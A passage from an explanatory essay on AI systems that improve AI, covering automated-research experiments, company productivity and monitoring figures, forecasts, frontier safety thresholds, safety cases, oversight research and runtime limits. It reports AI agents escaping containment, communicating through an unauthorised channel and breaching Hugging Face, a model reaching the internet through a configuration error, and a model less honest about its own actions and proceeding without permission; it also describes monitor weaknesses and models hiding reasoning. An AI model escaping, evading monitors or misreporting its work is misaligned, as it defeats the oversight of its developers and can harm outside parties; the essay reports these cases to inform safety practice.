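The best human entry had 0.87, and the agents' model came 8th of about 4,000. In the third round, the agents raised the internal score to a record by training heavily on equation puzzles, the model's weakest kind, but the leaderboard score barely changed. In the fourth round, the coordinator told them to stop trying to raise the internal score and to look for changes that might even lower it. The internal score fell and the leaderboard score rose.

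Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The change is less surprising given that people had supplied the coordinator with rules it could not alter. Under those rules, the leaderboard already outranked the internal test, and a gap between the two was a signal to act. The agents applied this advice well, but they didn't come up with it themselves.

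The leaderboard score isn't a fully independent test either, because the agents saw it between rounds and used it to plan the next round. Shi and colleagues ran the campaign once, on one model and one contest. They have since used the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but there are no human results to compare those with. The loop was also not fully recursive, because every round restarted from the code that people had checked and the newly trained model never took over the agents' job.

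*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own tools for diagnosing training runs as it goes. It beat a human-designed recipe by 4.39 points on a software-engineering task, though people still set up its workspace and approve expensive steps. *RSI-Prime* (2026) goes further by having agents train other models, then using the records of whole experiments to make the agents better at running later ones.

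Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports two tests of this kind run inside the company. In one, Claude gets code that trains a small model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against treating these figures as speed-ups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code was.

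In the other test, agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and that of a model trained on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a result of 70% would close half the gap. Two researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

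All of these tasks had an automatic score. When such a score is available, agents can already match or beat skilled people at improving a training process, which extends the results of self-play in games to AI research. None of the experiments produced anything like an intelligence explosion. The two that changed an agent or a model over successive rounds took weeks, and the second gained six points out of a hundred.

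### What the companies report

Companies can measure the loop in daily use, with the drawback that they choose the measures. The four figures below all come from Anthropic.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of new code (May 2026) | Lines added to the company's production code | Software that traces each line's origin |
| Engineers produced 8 times as much code (second quarter of 2026) | Lines per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | The same records |
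| Staff produced 4 times as much (March 2026) | The median answer of 130 research staff, compared with having no AI | A survey |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development (August 2026) | Work at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 | Ratings of internal records by Anthropic's own models |

Before Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of new code. The company's leaders have also quoted a figure of 90% or more, which includes throwaway scripts and experiments. The 80% figure is probably a little low, since other automatic tools, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines.

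The 26% figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it would find a problem, then develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Anthropic rated none of its work at level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was collaboration under close direction.

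Claude had led under 1% of the work in February, according to Mint, or 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Either way, the share rose very fast. But the model that rated the work, using Slack messages and other documents, was from the same family as the model that did it. People may also have written more about the agents' work as they came to rely on it, which could inflate the measured rise. Having outsiders rate a sample would help. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to its employees'.

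OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In September 2026, it said it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It based this judgement on its own measurements, and it says people still set its research priorities.

Anthropic's figures also show that people can watch only a small part of this work. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its busiest internal platform. Automatic monitors screened more than a billion of their decisions that month before the agents carried them out, and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A second system checks for problems afterwards, flagging about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automatic review and passing about 50 of them to people. People at Anthropic therefore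 rely on software to select what they review. The oversight premise depends on how many faults the monitors miss, which these figures don't measure.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Eight times as much code sounds like eight times the progress, but Anthropic itself calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that coding is only part of the job. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

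1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used for computers. If researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5, times as fast. Even instant coding would make the whole job only about 1.7 times as fast.

Work also piles up at the next stage, code review. Anthropic found that its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so it now has Claude check every change first. When the company tested this automatic reviewer on old code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website, all of which skilled engineers had missed.

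Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 repairs that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the repairs would have taken a person four years. No manager would have assigned someone to the work for that long, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company had moved four years ahead.

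People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on software they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, and a slowdown now seems unlikely at a company like Anthropic. But the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to distrust a survey in which people report a fourfold gain.

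The best measure would be the pace of progress in the models themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September 2026, reported no sustained doubling of that pace that the company could attribute to AI. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase in code.

### The length of task that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the most widely quoted measure of how far AI can work alone. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

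chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. The horizon refers to the person's working time, and the model may finish much sooner.

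In March 2024, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. A horizon that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with 8-fold if it doubles every four months and less than 4-fold if it doubles every 196 days.

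Individual readings are uncertain too. METR's table gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes, while Anthropic gives an hour and a half. With Anthropic's figure, the horizon grew 22-fold in the first of those two years and 8-fold in the second, which looks like a slowdown. With METR's figure, it grew 15-fold and then 12-fold, a much smaller slowdown.

METR's present tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and it calls any reading above that length unreliable. If, for example, the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours and b is again 1, a model that completes six of them has a horizon of 24 hours, one that completes seven has 37 hours, and one that completes eight has 64. A single lucky success can therefore add a day or more. METR needs longer tasks to fix this, and each one is expensive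 because METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on it.

Even a precise measurement on METR's tasks may not show how quickly AI is improving at AI research. The tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, like the training environments that companies build for their models. Models may therefore improve faster on these tasks than on work where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like, which includes much of AI research.

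### Research without an automatic score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 the main question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for model use, additional money for computing, and internet access, and asked it to write a paper good enough for the conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

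They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the original researchers took. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, found no effect, and presented that as a finding. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Although their instructions encouraged them to use the whole budget, they spent less than half of it on model use. They also exceeded the conference's length limit.

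The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. These reviewers raised many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text when they should have designed a better experiment, so the criticism did not lead to good research.

Anthropic has a more favourable result on judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This comparison favours the model because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.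 At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Anthropic gave Claude one moment at a time and already knew that each called for a decision. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had to notice for themselves, during six days of work, that their approach had failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues published what they could of the agents' work so that others could judge it. They also repeated the test on one paper with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and coding software, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

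Anonymous review would avoid the bias, but its decisions are inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. AI can also write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce the one that gets in. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its system to a conference workshop, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

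The results from Kirgis and colleagues are already becoming dated, because Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. Research judgement could improve as quickly as coding did. For now, though, their results are the best evidence that the loop has a stage where people do work that AI cannot.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

In the growth model described earlier, progress accelerates if k is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out by putting real numbers into a version of it. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

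(return to research) × (extra research per point) × (points gained from better algorithms) > 1

The first factor is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple every year, which makes the factor 1. They estimate the third factor at about 6.5, based on the historical relation between computing power and the index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle one must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each new point on the index has to increase effective research by at least 15%.

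They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, as the staff report, then each point corresponds to a 9% gain (the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09). This is well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required AI to make them roughly ten times as productive over the same period.

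The 9% is probably too high. Anthropic doubts its own survey, and research depends on computing power as well as staff time. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

But the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold, when every part of the process is counted. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the first factor rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. However, inputs may be growing faster than they assumed, which would lower the first factor and raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

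An average over 16 points also doesn't show any recent change. The latest models may add much more per point than 2025 models did. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is still below the threshold is therefore a reasonable best guess, but it doesn't rule out an acceleration soon.

### Forecasts

Forecasts are weaker evidence than any of these measurements because they combine the same uncertain data with people's opinions about the future. They are also easy to misread because they concern different questions.

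In August 2025, METR published a pilot study in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The median expert estimated a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups answered before the steep rise in AI-written code in 2026 and might answer differently now.

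Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, estimated in May 2026 that there was a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Clark sees evidence that outsiders don't, but he also works for a company that benefits when investors expect rapid progress.

In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them were asked about an argument close to Good's, that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. A little over half thought the argument was at least about as likely to be right as wrong, and the rest thought it unlikely. These researchers know the field well, but most had never worked on this question.

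In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over research at a leading company during 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of the year. The group has since revised its estimated dates more than once. Much of its reasoning extends METR's trend, as does Anthropic's statement that in 2027 AI could be doing tasks that take a person weeks. Forecasts based on the same trend will all be wrong if it changes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

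Clark's 60% and the panel's 8% to 20% are forecasts of different events, so they disagree less than they seem to. An AI system that needed two years and a vast amount of computing to build its successor would meet Clark's condition without speeding anything up. Growth could also triple while people still chose every research problem, if AI did enough of the other work. The panel's question is more useful for the speed premise, because people who have to check each new model need to know how soon the next one will arrive.

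## Safety measures before deployment and the objections to them

Checking a new AI model takes weeks or months, and its developer keeps improving it in the meantime. Most of the safety measures proposed for fast-learning systems follow from this.

A developer can't count on self-training to stop near human level, so it should decide in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. A system may pass people within one training run, so testing has to begin during the run. The safeguards should be working before the system gains those abilities, because people may be unable to correct it afterwards. Because improvements may extend to tasks that nobody tested, the developer should also limit what the deployed system can do and expand its use in stages.

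Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example of a threshold set in advance. If a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure consumers can't easily get that help, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. People who disagree about how soon such a model will arrive can still agree on what its developer should do.

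Widening use in small enough stages limits the damage from faults that testing missed. If a system fails in a share p of uses, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A hospital that sees no failures in 1,000 uses can therefore be fairly confident that the system fails less than 0.3% of the time. But it could still see up to 30 failures if the next stage is 10,000 uses, compared with about six if it is 2,000. Thirty failures would be terrible in a system that sets drug doses, though they might be tolerable in a booking system.

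### How early to start

Suppose that ability doubles every four months, as some recent measurements of task length suggest, and that assessing a model takes two months. Ability then grows by a factor of 2^(2/4), or 1.41, during the assessment. To finish in time, the developer has to start when ability is at 1/1.41, or about 71%, of the threshold. In general,

starting point = threshold × 2^(−a/d)

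where a is the time needed and d is the doubling time. If the threshold were a task that takes a person 40 hours, work would have to start at about 28 hours.

| Doubling time | Start at, if two months are needed | Start at, if four months are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 81% | 65% |
| 4 months | 71% | 50% |
| 89 days | 62% | 39% |

The last column is probably more realistic, because a developer that finds a danger still has to build the safeguards. Tests also tend to understate ability. If testers elicit only 80% of a model's ability, the 71% becomes a measured score of about 57%.

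In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had reached Critical, the company's most serious level of ability in cyberattacks. It tightened its monitoring at once and confirmed the rating only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Waiting for certainty would have delayed the tighter monitoring by more than three weeks.

The formula assumes smooth growth, but abilities can appear suddenly as models get bigger. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which discusses the company's original 2023 policy, mentions an ability that emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, and infers that a dangerous one might emerge over a threefold increase. At the time, OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute and Anthropic at every fourfold increase, so a threefold increase could fall between two of Anthropic's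 tests but not between two of OpenAI's. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* adds that users will find ways to get more out of a model than its testers did, so the thresholds need a margin for that too.

The formula does not help if a system improves as fast as self-play programs have in games. If ability doubled every 12 hours, it would double about 120 times during a two-month assessment, and no starting point would be low enough. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. Monthly inspections would have missed its progress from random play to that level.

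Developers have to schedule tests for such a run by its progress rather than by date. DeepMind did this to measure playing strength, comparing a new version of AlphaGo Zero with the best earlier one after every 1,000 training steps, or about every six minutes. A developer could run a quick automatic safety check just as often and stop training for a longer one whenever computing power or test scores had risen by a set amount. Ten one-day stops would lengthen a three-day run to 13 days. If training continued during the tests, each result would apply to an earlier version of the system, though the developer could go back to a saved copy of that version.

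Companies have accepted part of the case for safety measures. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), developers typically plan tests during training and both before and after deployment. Testers of self-play systems should look at the problems a system sets itself as well as its test scores. Yu, Mou and colleagues warn that such a system can amplify biases in its starting examples without any immediate effect on those scores.

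### Thresholds for AI that improves AI

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What the company requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | AI helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Strong security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman AI research scientist, or new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
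| Anthropic | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one | Public risk reports that assess the danger and the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Still tighter security, and the same review |

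OpenAI set its present risk levels in April 2025, when it stopped distinguishing low from medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In August 2026 the company said it would revise the framework again to combine its safeguards for training and deployment.

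Anthropic has changed its policy more. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes the earlier version, which required an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. The February 2026 version relies instead on regular risk reports and published safety plans. It also drops the promise to pause whenever safeguards are inadequate, so Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind, by contrast, strengthened its policy in September 2025 by extending its safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

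Several of these triggers can be confirmed only after the event. If OpenAI produced a new generation of models every four weeks for three months, it would already have three new generations when it met that condition, leaving no margin for preparation. The measurements of AI research described earlier could give a warning, but no company has said what values would lead it to start preparing.

The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also objects that OpenAI never defines the safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. It adds that, in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger that no outside organisation had evaluated.

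All these thresholds are also about recursive self-improvement. A training loop that became superhuman at one dangerous skill without helping anyone build better AI would not cross any of them. It could trigger only the companies' separate thresholds, such as those for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Harm before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the attack. The activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, so a rule that covered only models due for release would not have applied to it.

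Experts disagreed about whether the incident had crossed OpenAI's Critical line. One expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network replied in effect that if this wasn't Critical, OpenAI should explain how the threshold worked. A threshold is of limited use for planning if experts can't apply it to a real break-in. Kasirzadeh (2024) had already warned in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* that developers gave little rigorous justification for where they set their thresholds.

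OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It later replayed the record of the incident through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This test favours the system, because OpenAI built it knowing what had happened.

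A second incident in September was a better test. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, after its own agents had searched for ways out of the training environment and its engineers had repaired the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes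 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that, three weeks after training resumed, neither organisation had verified this.

In the summer, OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and separately put its largest planned run on hold, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). That hold was still in place on 18 August. The post also reports that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it covers. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

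Testing before release also led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September. OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pressed on with tasks without asking the user's permission. People could recognise these faults even though the model outperforms most of them at many things.

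### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems.

OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star", but accepts that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

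The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what the documents should cover. Developers should clean the training tasks so that models don't earn reward for cheating, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. They should use partly trained versions of the model to attack their own containment, keep records that nobody can alter, and have live monitoring that can pause a run. The automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide it from the monitors.

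Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that agents will try to escape during a run, a 5% chance that the containment fails if they do, and a 10% chance that the monitors then miss the escape. If the failures are independent, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,000. But if whatever makes the containment fail also makes the monitors miss the escape, the chance is 1 in 200. The weakness METR and Redwood found, which could have hidden actions from the monitors, is a reason to examine the assumption of independence closely.

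Anthropic would aim for a safety case that gives a checkable argument that the chance of catastrophe is below some limit, since it considers a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world probably infeasible. Nobody has good figures for the probabilities in the example, so for now a safety case is mostly useful for making developers write down their assumptions.

OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a wider process with three stages: research, use by its own employees, and release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and frontier training runs without a live internet connection. OpenAI's own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may review the decisions, whereas in aviation a regulator outside the company would review them.

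### What the law requires

The AI laws in force in the European Union and California mostly require developers to assess risks and disclose what they find. None of them requires a developer to get an official's approval before continuing a training run.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a set amount of training computation, so the notice can be due before training ends. A voluntary code of practice also asks developers to run lighter tests at chosen points during development, based, for example, on computing power or stage of training. Separate rules for high-risk uses, including requirements for human oversight, do not yet apply.

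California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to report on each new frontier model when they release it, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. If AI ability doubles every 89 days, it could double between summaries.

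New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier draft would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed that ban. Since 2025, Illinois has prohibited AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use it for tasks such as administration.

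California penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, so it matters which promises a company puts in them. OpenAI (2026) says its *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how it meets legal requirements, and it keeps practices that go beyond the law in its separate *Preparedness Framework*. The governance framework applies to models released to the public and, only in some cases, to internal ones. The safety cases, the 30-minute rule and the pauses are voluntary.

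Governments also lack the information to judge how fast AI development is moving. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting on how much research companies have automated or how much computing power their AI research agents use. They also point out that these agents have insider access to a company's most sensitive code and models. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that developers disclose the dates of a training run, the computing power it will use, the ability they expect, and whether that ability comes near a threshold.

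### Whether weaker overseers can supervise stronger systems

All of this assumes that somebody can tell whether a system is behaving well. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large experiment on that question in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of human supervisors. They trained a model about as capable as GPT-2 on a set of tasks, then used its answers, including its mistakes, to train the much stronger GPT-4.

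GPT-4 outperformed the weaker teacher that trained it, which it could not have done by only copying the teacher. On language tasks, it closed about half the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach when trained on correct answers. A method that encouraged it to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with the teacher raised this to nearly 80%. When predicting which chat reply people would prefer, it seldom closed more than a fifth of the gap.

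A strong model can beat its teacher in this way because it already knows a lot about the task from human text, and the teacher's answers mainly show it what to do. Supervision may work less well for abilities that a system taught itself. The experiment also gave the model no reason to hide what it knew. In Anthropic's 2026 test, described earlier, AI agents nearly closed the gap, but their method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

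The success of oversight depends heavily on how far ahead the stronger system is. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, estimated how well oversight would work if each trusted model helped to supervise a slightly stronger one. For a system 400 Elo points ahead of the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 52% in debates, 14% in a game of deception, 10% in finding harmful code that the stronger model had planted, and 9% in a war game. AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,400 Elo points ahead of the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol.

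Overseers can also use AI tools. In 2024, OpenAI researchers planted bugs in code and found that models trained to write criticism caught more of them than paid human reviewers, although the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Checking a reported bug is much easier than finding one. These results support the oversight premise when the gap in ability is large but weaken it when the gap is small. That is another reason to test often, while each version is only a little better than one people already understand.

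### Runtime limits and fallback controllers

The system that oversees a moving machine's controller can be much simpler than the controller itself. Engineers pair a complex controller, which may be a trained network, with a basic one they have checked thoroughly. A monitor lets the complex controller run as long as the basic one could still bring the machine to safety, and switches to the basic one before that becomes impossible.

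If a car is travelling at 20 metres a second, can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and has a monitor and brakes that take half a second to react, it covers 10 metres before braking and 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, while braking. The monitor therefore has to take over when an obstacle is about 43 metres away. It can do this without any explanation of why the network is driving towards the obstacle, and the basic controller only has to be able to stop the car. Many F-16s carry a similar system for human pilots, which pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground and then hands back control. On the X-62A test flights, the safety pilot was the fallback.

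A monitor that takes over from the machine works only if there is a safe state the machine can reach in time. A car can usually stop, but a drone over a crowded street can't safely switch off its motors. In treating sepsis, doing nothing could kill the patient, so a hospital would have to cap the doses a program may give and pass unusual cases to a doctor. The monitor also needs accurate sensors, and if it is too cautious, it will take over so often that the machine loses much of its value.

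Limits on software agents work on different time scales. OpenAI can stop the output of models in its research systems within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A car at the speed above would travel 700 metres in that time, but in July more than 30 hours passed between the escape and the breach, so a 35-second stop would have been fast enough if anyone had known to order it.

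### Delay can cost lives

Suppose a medical AI would save 1,200 lives a year. Assessing it for two months before anyone uses it then means that 200 people die whom it would have saved. The delay is justified if, say, the assessment has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill more than 4,000 people, but not if doctors would notice the same fault after ten deaths and switch the AI off.

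The objection that delay harms patients succeeds wherever people can catch errors early and reverse them, but it is weak where a fault could spread before anyone noticed, as it could if every hospital installed the same update overnight. A trial in a few hospitals reduces the harm from delay because some patients benefit while the evidence comes in. Hassan Shahidi of the Flight Safety Foundation argues, in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, that people adopt a technology more willingly when they trust that someone is managing its risks. This is plausible, but it doesn't help patients who die during the delay.

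### Rivals may not wait

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead to one that takes less care. Company policies reflect this worry. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI θα αλλάξει τους μηχανισμούς ασφαλείας* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson's view that going slowly matters most while AI is taking over AI research, which is also when going first would be most valuable.

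The pauses of 2026 show that a leading company can stop some of its training for days or weeks without a rival's agreement, but not that it would stop for a year. OpenAI's leaders seem to share the worry, since they have asked for common rules. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers keep their models below a shared limit on ability until they could monitor them better. A week later the company called on developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold, so that careful companies would not be at a disadvantage, as RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports.

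A shared limit requires a measure that works across developers, and nobody has a good one. Pachocki suggests measuring how well a model predicts text that its developer has set aside for testing. Exame points out that each company tests on different data, and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing this score. Reinforcement learning is one of those later stages, so a limit based on prediction alone could miss the kind of learning that the safety argument is about.

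### Tests can miss rare failures

Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. A system that passed could still fail 300 times in 300 million outputs. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Years of ordinary play did not reveal the attacks that beat the best Go programs.

These points are true, so passing a test can't be the only condition for high-stakes use. But they are a poor reason to skip testing, because the same rare failures would otherwise first appear in use. A deliberate search can expose some of them beforehand, as it did in Go and in OpenAI's training environment. Runtime limits and deploying in small stages then reduce the harm from failures the search misses.

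### Narrow superhuman systems have a good record

Chess programs have been stronger than any person for about 20 years and have hurt nobody. Calculators have outperformed people at arithmetic for longer. If the argument for precaution applied to everything superhuman, both would have needed safety cases.

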